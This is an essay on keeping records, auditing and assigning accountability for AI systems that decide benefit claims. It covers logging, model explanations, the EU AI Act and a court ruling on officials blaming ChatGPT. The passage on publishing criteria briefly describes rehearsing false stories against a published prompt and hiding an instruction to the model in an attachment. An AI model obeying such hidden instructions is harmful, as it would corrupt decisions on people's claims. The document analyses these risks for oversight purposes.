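| What did the agency decide? | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| What information did the decision rest on? | The file, but not what the reviewer read | The exact input, if the agency stored it | The same, but nobody may have thought to store it |
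| Which rule applied? | The official rule, but not the reviewer's reading of it | The criteria in force that day | Often unknown |
| Would a different fact have changed the result? | The reviewer can only guess | The auditor can test it, if the same model still runs | The same, if anyone can still run the system |
| Who could have corrected the rule? | Usually someone other than the reviewer | The named criteria-setter | Nobody |

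A signature can also hide how much of a decision came from a machine. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the algorithm, an arrangement some researchers call "quasi-automation". A record that names only the officer is accurate, but it leads the auditor to examine the officer's judgment instead of the algorithm. Where the claims agency keeps reviewers, it should log what the AI recommended, when the reviewer saw the recommendation and what the reviewer had decided before seeing it.

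On this comparison, relocation is the easiest arrangement to audit, but only if an outsider can read the criteria and repeat the decision. Having people set criteria guarantees only that the criteria exist. Even an agency with excellent criteria-setters might be unable to repeat its decisions if it rents a model that the vendor later retires. An agency could also log everything without having anyone set criteria.

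### Running the same claim again

Once a vendor has retired a model, the auditor can only find out what its successor would have decided. The agency could avoid this by using a model for which it holds its own copy of the weights, the numbers that training produces. It could also require the vendor to keep old versions available for as long as people can appeal. If it can do neither, it can run a sample of claims through the model many times while it is still in use and store the results.

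A model's name alone may not identify it precisely enough. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had two open models explain refusals, then repeated the test with their weights stored at higher precision. Changes in the share of explanations that passed ranged from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 9, though some of that may be chance.

The same model can answer the same question differently, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Some systems let the user turn this off, so that the model always takes the most likely next word. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models and repeated 1,264 questions unchanged. None of the choices differed, but this was within a single run, on models that Rastogi controlled. Arunkumar V used five commercial models through their vendors'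 interfaces and had no control over the randomness. An agency that rents its model may be in the same position.

When the claims agency tested new wording, two runs of its old criteria differed on 10 of 1,000 claims. At that rate, running all 100,000 claims again would change about 1,000 decisions. An auditor should therefore run a disputed claim perhaps 20 times. If the AI refuses it every time, the chance of a different answer is probably below 14%. If it refuses 12 times and accepts 8, the original refusal depended largely on luck, and the criteria-setter now knows of a claim the criteria don't settle.

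The auditor also needs the input exactly as the model received it. Rastogi put the same kind of instruction either at the end of an existing message or in a separate message. On the only model with results for both placements, the probability of an answer differed by an order of magnitude in at least 178 of 504 cases. Keeping the original file isn't enough, because a model may receive only part of it, as the Veterans Affairs tool did.

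None of this is possible if a vendor keeps the criteria secret. If the agency buys a fraud score from a company that treats its prompt as a trade secret, the agency can log every score but can't tell an auditor what raised a particular score. This arrangement also fails the first condition of the test for relocation, because nobody at the agency sets the criteria or has them in writing.

### The AI's own explanation

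Having the AI write down its reasons would be much easier, but those reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision, because the model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text.

Rastogi's experiment tests this. Rastogi gives a model a question, such as which of two films had the director who died later, along with four candidate answers and a short profile of each. The model picks one answer, then names a candidate it ruled out and a fact missing from that candidate's profile, such as the director's date of death. Rastogi adds a sentence supplying that fact and asks again. As a control, Rastogi instead adds an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

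With three models, the stated reasons did seem to matter. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the edited candidate, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the difference wasn't statistically clear with three other models, or when the original three chose among six candidates. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in another one, so part of the effect may come from adding any text to that profile.

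About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. An auditor can catch such an error by comparing the explanation with the file. The models were small and the questions were trivia, so a large current model reading claims might do much better.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives more reason to trust explanations. In the study, 18 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, each answered questions, for instance about a patient's risk of heart disease, and explained their answers. Another AI then tried to predict how the model would answer a related question with different details. The explanations often improved these predictions, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information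 about its criteria that other models' explanations lack, though the study also found significant room for improvement. Even if a model's explanations usually help predict its behaviour, its explanation of a particular refusal can still omit a factor that mattered.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to look for such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The method reports any factor that significantly shifts the model's decisions but is missing from its written reasoning. The claims agency could test a claimant's postcode or the language of a doctor's letter this way, since reading the explanations alone wouldn't reveal such an effect.

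A model's explanation of a decision can be true but incomplete. Arunkumar V describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which disqualifies it. The model's explanation mentions only the assets. The family could bring its assets under the limit, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar V had 20 models explain decisions made by fixed rules. The study used seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance and student aid, and collected 141,750 explanations. Among refusals with several possible reasons, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full. In 37% of these, no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the refusal. The commercial models did far better, giving people enough to act on in 92% to 99% of such refusals.

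The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which may have encouraged models to stop at one reason. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct didn't help, because the reasons were usually correct already. The claims agency can check its own refusal letters better by changing the facts a letter cites, running the claim again, and adding to the letter if the AI still refuses.

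An explanation therefore belongs in the record as a lead for the auditor. The input, the criteria and the results of changing them are stronger evidence.

### The minimum record

The aai-institute's guidance on the AI Act recommends logging inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and users' changes, and defining who may see the logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a longer record, called "decision–action lineage", that runs from the source data through the decision to its effects. The claims agency needs a record of each decision and a separate record of each version of its criteria.

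For the woman whose father died a week before the deadline, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 48213, decided 27 March 2026 at 10:42 |
| Input as the model received it | Full text of the form, one attachment and the call log, with nothing cut off. Event on 5 January, father's death on 27 February, claim received on 26 March |
| Criteria | Late claims, version 3 |
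| Model | The vendor's dated version number, the full prompt and all settings |
| Raw output | The AI's whole answer, word for word |
| Decision the software read from it | Treat as on time |
| AI's explanation | "Filed 27 days after a death in the close family" |
| Human change | None. No person read the claim before the decision took effect |
| Later checks | Blind sample audit on 20 April, both readers agreed |

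The raw output and the decision are separate entries because software can misread a model's answer. Rastogi found that in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, one rule for extracting the model's choice picked the candidate the model had just rejected. If the agency stored only the word "refuse", nobody could discover that the AI had written "I would not refuse this claim". The entry for human changes should never be blank, since a blank could mean either that nobody read the claim or that someone read it but didn't record doing so.

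Now suppose that the man who learned of his brother's death six weeks late wins an appeal, and the agency corrects its criteria. It would record the new version as follows:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Late claims, version 4, replaces version 3 from 18 May 2026 |
| Text | Full wording and decided examples, with the changes marked |
| Reason for the revision | The legislation counts 30 days from when the claimant learns of a death, but version 3 counted from the date of death |
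| How the agency found the fault | A successful appeal |
| People | Names of the drafter, the lawyer who checked the legislation and the criteria-setter who approved the text |
| Test results | The new version changed 58 of 1,000 past late claims. People who decided those 58 blind agreed with it on 50 |
| Effect on earlier decisions | About 200 refusals a year to reopen |

Each decision record names a version of the criteria, so the agency can list the late claims it refused under version 3 and search the stored inputs for those claims for a death. If it kept only signatures or outputs, it would have to go through thousands of files to find those 200 people. The agency should also record who monitors the system and who can intervene. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this.

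An outside auditor needs some assurance that the records are complete and that nobody rewrote them after an appeal. To check completeness, the auditor can compare the number of records with the number of decision letters. To guard against rewriting, the agency can send the auditor a hash of each day's records the same evening. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.

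### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires much less than this. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results. For a system that decides benefit claims, it doesn't mention recording the prompt, the model version or who approved the criteria.

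The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Deployers must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Data protection law may do so, because complete claim records contain medical letters and other private information. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so if a vendor stores an agency's logs, the contract should entitle the agency to copies.

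Six months would often be too short a time to keep logs. Michigan's agency began making automated fraud findings in October 2013 and was still reviewing fraud cases in 2017. If it had kept its logs for only six months, the earliest would have been gone by April 2014. The claims agency should keep each record at least until the claimant can no longer appeal, and longer if it may have to reopen old decisions.

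The Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on systems that grant or deny essential public benefits, and that section probably covers the claims agency. A private insurer may be exempt. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that under the draft, a system used only for claims management falls outside the category for life and health insurance.

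For a new system like the agency's, the logging duties start on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether rewriting a prompt would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

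### Whether to publish the criteria

Claimants' records should stay private, but there is a good case for publishing the criteria. If the agency had published its criteria, a lawyer at a claimants' organisation might have noticed, before anyone was refused, that starting the 30 days on the date of death conflicted with the legislation. Outside experts could criticise the Veterans Affairs prompt in detail only because they could read it. Publishing the criteria would also let claimants see in advance which excuses the agency accepts.

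The usual objection is that people will game published criteria. If they respond to the 30-day limit by filing sooner, publication has done some good. But the agency also accepts a claimant's excuse unless a document contradicts it, and people who read that rule will learn that they can invent an illness. Even then, a liar gets only what they would have received by filing on time, because the excuse doesn't make an invalid claim valid. Publishing fraud checks is more dangerous, because if the agency announces that a person reads every claim above $5,000, it can expect many claims just below that amount.

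A published prompt also lets people rehearse, as authors could with a journal's official prompt. Suppose one in ten wordings of a false story gets past the AI. A person who submits one version without seeing the prompt has a 10% chance of success, but someone with the prompt and the same model can test 20 versions before submitting one. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. They could also practise hiding an instruction to the model in an attachment.

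Keeping the criteria secret is also unfair, because it mainly disadvantages people who claim once and have no adviser. An adviser who submits 500 claims a year will gradually work out what the AI accepts.

The agency could publish everything that affects whether someone is entitled to money, including the definitions, decided examples, test results and reasons for each revision. It could show the exact prompt and the fraud checks only to auditors, who would have to confirm that the prompt contains no unpublished grounds for refusal. The agency could also publish old prompts after a delay, but if the wording changes little from quarter to quarter, an old prompt reveals most of the current one.

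Giving auditors access works only if they can run their own test claims and report what they find. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

The amended AI Act lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation kept under the Act, in machine-readable form, when they need it for their work. The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, must request the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary. For auditors without this right, the agency could agree in advance that they may publish any conclusion and must withhold only the details that would help someone cheat.

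## Deciding who answers for the outcome

The claims agency's records show who approved each version of its criteria, but they don't oblige anyone to act. When the man who learned late of his brother's death asks why the agency refused his claim, someone has to answer him and correct the mistake.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). A person or organisation is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, if they have to explain and justify what they did, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences.

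The person accountable for an AI review process also needs power over the outcome. Someone who couldn't have changed a decision can only describe it as a bystander would, and punishing them doesn't improve the next decision. The table applies these requirements to the agency's options.

| Requirement | Case reviewer | Criteria-setter | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a claimant find out who it is? | Yes, if the letter names the reviewer | Yes, if the agency publishes the name | No, only the agency as a whole |
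| Does that person have power over the outcome? | Over one claim, in about six minutes | Over all future claims of that kind, but usually not over one claimant's case | Nobody has it |
| What can they explain? | Why they agreed with the AI | Why the rule says what it says | Nobody has the job of explaining |
| Can they face consequences? | Yes, often for other people's mistakes | Yes, if someone checks how the criteria work out | The agency may lose in court, but no individual has to answer |

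Neither a case reviewer nor a criteria-setter can do the whole job. The reviewer could have paid the man, but only the criteria-setter, who had never heard of him, could have changed the rule that led to the refusal.

Accountability is also different from liability, which is a legal duty to compensate someone. An agency can be liable for a wrongful refusal that none of its staff can explain. Someone who sets the criteria may have to explain a bad rule to the agency's board without personally owing anyone money.

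### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can protect those systems in a similar way. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened.

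One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts of the accident emphasised the operators' mistakes, though other people had designed the panel that misled them.

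The claims agency could easily treat its reviewers this way. If they read every claim and catch 30% of the AI's 2,000 errors, they miss 1,400 a year, or more than 230 per reviewer. A newspaper could report any of those errors and name the reviewer who missed it. The agency could then discipline that reviewer and say it had dealt with the problem, while the other five went on missing errors at the same rate.

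Testing reviewers with planted errors is a fairer way to decide whether to blame an individual. If all six reviewers catch about 30% of planted errors of the same kind, the one whose mistake became public did no worse than anyone else in that job would have. The fault then lies with whoever set the workload or designed the screen. If the other five catch 80% and this reviewer catches 10%, it is reasonable to ask how that reviewer was working.

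Having people set the criteria doesn't remove this danger. Suppose the claims manager signs the criteria, but someone else chose the model, set the launch date and refused to pay for audits. The signature would make the manager the obvious person to blame for errors they had no way of finding.

### When everyone contributed and nobody answers

Blame can also be spread among so many people that nobody answers for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 paper on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

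The agency's mistaken rule on deaths could have come about in the following way. An experienced reviewer drafted it to count 30 days from the date of death, because that date appears on the certificate. An engineer liked this because the AI could find the date easily. The lawyer checked the length of the period against the legislation, but not its starting point. Claimants' representatives commented on other parts of the draft, and the criteria-setter approved it because the lawyer had. Each of them acted in a way that seemed reasonable, and each can truthfully point to someone else's part in the mistake. Robodebt had a similar problem on a much larger scale, with officials in two departments handling different parts of the scheme.

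The agency could investigate how much each person contributed, but the refused man shouldn't have to wait for the result. It can instead decide in advance that one person answers for the final text, regardless of who introduced the mistake. That person has to explain the rule, correct it and find the other people it affected. Blame is a separate question, and that person may well not deserve any.

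### The humanities grants ruling

On 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case in which officials tried to place responsibility on the AI itself. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US government agency that funds research, teaching and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature. In early April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), calls this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

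The president had ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated existing grants' connection to DEI as high, medium, low or none. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from DOGE, the cost-cutting body that had also sent Lavingia to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

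ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but not one for veterans in West Texas.

ChatGPT was only one of the filters. Fox also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and DOGE treated grants as suspect because the previous administration had awarded them. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had been marked as related to DEI.

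The termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, but DOGE staff wrote them and typed his signature. McDonald had seen ChatGPT's explanations in a spreadsheet, though nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote them. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, and conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

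A grantee who asked who had cancelled their grant could therefore have received several answers. The letter named McDonald, and the government maintained in court that he had made the final decision. But NEH's chief information officer told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the grant without the staff's knowledge. The government then attributed the DEI labels to ChatGPT.

### Why the court rejected the ChatGPT defence

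As McMahon describes it, the government suggested there was no real constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government makes the milder claim that Fox used ChatGPT only to highlight how a grant might relate to DEI and to inform the reasons on the list.

McMahon rejected the government's argument because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and had also adopted the results. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. He copied the explanations word for word into the spreadsheets and defended some of them under oath. McMahon compared the government's position to that of a lawyer who submits invented case citations and then blames the AI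 that produced them.

The judge concluded that an AI's classifications are the government's own "for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them as part of its official actions. She also called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf" and looked for the people who had actually controlled the outcome. Elish worries that people will instead blame whoever is nearest to the decision, and McDonald was the obvious person to blame here.

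This reasoning about ChatGPT is separate from the court's reasons for finding the terminations unlawful:

- **Free speech.** The government cancelled grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked or with the previous administration. NEH grants support private expression, so this violated the First Amendment.
- **Equal protection.** It used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick out grants for cancellation, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
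- **Statutory authority.** Congress gave power over the grants to NEH's chair, and no law let DOGE staff decide which ones to cancel.

None of these findings makes it unlawful to use AI to review grants. If Fox had sorted the descriptions by hand on the same grounds, the terminations would have been just as unlawful. The answer to the ChatGPT defence matters because it stopped the government from using the AI to distance itself from the grounds for its decisions.

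### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling shows that people who set the criteria can make their organisation responsible for decisions on cases they never read, even if they set the criteria badly. Fox's process would fail the test for relocation because his main criterion had no definition, he lacked the knowledge and the legal authority to set it, and he did not seriously check the results. The court still attributed the classifications to the government.

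It is less clear who would answer for an error that nobody intended or foresaw. ChatGPT's label for the Boston Pops recordings was wrong on any sensible definition of DEI, but the court said it didn't matter whether the labels were correct, because the injury came from cancelling grants based on them. At the claims agency, by contrast, the rule on hospital discharge dates is lawful, but the AI overlooks dates in small type despite careful testing. The court did not need to decide whether anyone is liable for a mistake like that.

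The case also doesn't settle who answers for the outcome when a vendor supplies the criteria. Fox wrote his own prompt, although he let ChatGPT define the most important word in it. An agency that buys a fraud score may never see the criteria behind it. Part of McMahon's reasoning might still apply, because the agency chose the product and acted on the score, but the agency could argue that it hadn't defined anything.

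The ruling applies less directly to private organisations, because the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's equal protection rule restrict the government. A journal that rejects a paper or an insurer that refuses a claim would answer under other law, such as contract or discrimination law. A court might find the ruling's reasoning persuasive in such a case, but the ruling doesn't require the court to apply it.

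No official had to pay, either. The plaintiffs sued Fox, Cavanaugh and the others in their official capacity, and the court awarded no damages. It declared the terminations unlawful, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify the grantees, and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds, but didn't order immediate payment. The government bore the consequences as an institution, which helps the grantees but may do little to deter the next official in Fox's position.

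The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that brought the case, reports that the government appealed on 6 July 2026, a day before the deadline. The government must comply with the ruling in the meantime. ACLS has a separate appeal about closed NEH offices and programmes (ACLS, *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, 2026). The government's appeal may not produce a clearer rule on AI, since a higher court could uphold the result solely because DOGE lacked authority, without discussing ChatGPT.

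### From individual to institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that officials rely too much on individual overseers. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee these systems and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

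He proposes two-stage institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency would need approval before adopting the algorithm.

For the claims agency, this would mean publishing its measurements before it launched the AI. It would have to report that having a person check every claim prevents a net 110 errors a year, rather than simply promise that the checks would happen. People could then ask whether the agency should use the AI, improve the check or spend the money on something else. This puts the burden on the managers who decide to use the system, and they have far more control over it than a reviewer does.

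The main objection is that when people are responsible for a policy rather than for each decision, an injured person has nobody to argue with about their own case. Suppose a carer was too exhausted to file on time, and the criteria don't mention exhaustion. The committee that approved the criteria in public two years ago can explain why it accepted a 2% error rate. That doesn't help the carer, who wants someone to listen to what happened and decide whether the agency should pay her.

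People can sometimes challenge a policy together, and written criteria make this easier. McMahon let the NEH grantees sue as a group because the same officials had applied common criteria to all of them, so the court could judge the terminations together. She contrasted this with a case against Walmart, in which the Supreme Court refused to let employees sue as a group because local supervisors had made the decisions at their own discretion. If the claims agency refused people under one written rule, they might likewise be able to bring one challenge. This would be harder if six reviewers had refused them, each following different private habits.

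But a group challenge is slow, and a claimant who has lost their only income can't wait a year for a ruling. The NEH grantees went to court in May 2025 and won a year later. At least four of the seven individual plaintiffs had grant periods that ended before the ruling, and some said they had taken leave from their jobs to do the work. The court had earlier suspended the cancellations and kept the money from going to anyone else, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, it did not order NEH to pay the grants.

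Democratic approval doesn't guarantee good criteria either. In the NEH case, the government defended the terminations partly as a way to pursue the goals of an elected administration. McMahon accepted that this could be a legitimate interest, but not that it justified the officials' grounds for the terminations. A majority can approve a rule that is unlawful or harms a small group, so people need a way to contest even an approved rule.

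Green's argument is a convincing reason not to rely on case reviewers to make a bad system safe, but it isn't a reason to do without a person who can hear an individual's case. That person would need to see far fewer people than a reviewer who glances at every claim, and have enough time and authority to change the result.

### Assigning the duties at the claims agency

The claims agency could divide responsibility as follows.

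| Duty | Who has it | Power | Answers to | If they neglect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the criteria | The claims manager | Can change, withdraw or stop using any criterion | The agency's board, in a published quarterly report | The board appoints someone else |
| Overturn individual decisions | An appeals officer outside the claims department | Can change any decision within the limits of the legislation | The claimant, and an independent tribunal | The tribunal reverses the decision, and the board reviews repeated failures |
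| Supply the model | The vendor | Can change the model only after giving notice | The agency, under the contract | The vendor pays for the repair, or loses the contract |
| Suspend the system | A three-person panel, with at least two members from outside the agency | Can stop the AI for one criterion, one kind of decision or all claims | The legislature | The legislature replaces the members |
| Provide staff and money | The chief executive | Sets the budget for audits, appeals and case reading | The board | The board holds the chief executive responsible for the resulting errors |

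The claims manager owns the criteria, and a competent person must be able to do that job. Even a good AI will make hundreds of errors a year on 100,000 claims, so punishing the manager for each one would be unfair and would give the manager a reason not to look for errors. The board should instead ask whether the manager tested each new version, read claims every week and acted on reported faults in time. If a fault is found in March and the manager is still using the same wording in September without a good reason, the manager should face consequences.

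The chief executive's duty protects the manager from taking the blame for errors the manager had little power to prevent. If the manager asks for 750 hours of auditing and gets 200, the agency should record who refused the rest and why. The chief executive is then largely responsible for any error that the full audit would probably have found.

The appeals officer shouldn't work for the claims manager, because every successful appeal may reveal a fault in the manager's criteria. The officer also needs to be able to depart from those criteria, or they would have to refuse the carer for the same reason the AI did. If the legislation allows any good reason for filing late, the officer can hear the carer's account and accept exhaustion, even though the written definition doesn't cover it.

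That decision helps her but not the other carers who gave up after the first letter. The officer should therefore report each departure from the criteria to the claims manager, who then has 30 days to either change the criteria or explain in writing why this claimant is different. Without that step, the agency could repeat what happened under Robodebt, where winning an appeal helped only the person who brought it. If 600 people appeal each year and each case takes two hours, the officer would spend 1,200 hours a year on appeals, less than one full-time job.

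The agency's contract should require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, to report faults that other customers find, and to answer the agency's questions within a fixed time. It should also settle who pays when a change causes errors. If the vendor updates the model without notice and the new version stops treating depression as a serious illness, the vendor should pay to decide the affected claims again, because the agency had no chance to test the change. If the vendor gave a month's notice and the agency didn't run its tests, the agency should pay.

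The vendor will probably want to cap its liability, and it may refuse to answer for criteria the agency wrote. That refusal seems fair for a rule such as the one on deaths, which the AI followed correctly. Whatever the vendor and the agency agree, a claimant who has been refused money should be able to deal with the agency alone, without having to work out whether the model or the prompt was at fault before someone will look at their case.

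The panel needs its own power to suspend the AI. The claims manager can stop using a criterion but may be reluctant to, because stopping creates a backlog and looks like an admission of failure. The panel also needs to decide in advance what would trigger a suspension. For example, it might act if a blind sample audit finds an error rate above the agency's tolerance, a tribunal rejects a criterion, or the vendor changes the model without notice.

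Suspension is a credible threat only if the agency can keep working without the AI. If the panel stopped the AI for all 360 routine claims a day, reading them carefully at fifteen minutes each would take 90 hours, and the six reviewers have only 42 hours between them. A narrower suspension may be practical. If the AI refuses 20% of routine claims, the panel could let it keep paying claims but require a person to decide the 72 it would have refused. This would take 18 hours a day, which is about three reviewers' work, and leave the other three roughly half an hour for each of the 40 complicated claims. Some wrongful payments would continue, but the agency would no longer refuse routine claims based only on the decision of an AI it had reason to distrust.

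The man who learned late of his brother's death would deal first with the appeals officer, who can pay him once it is clear that the legislation entitles him to the money. The claims manager would then have to fix the rule and find the other people refused under it. If the manager kept using the rule, the panel could stop the AI from deciding those claims. The vendor would owe nothing, because its model did what the agency had asked. If small type on a hospital's letters had caused the refusal instead, the appeals officer would still pay the claimant first, and the agency could argue with the vendor afterwards.
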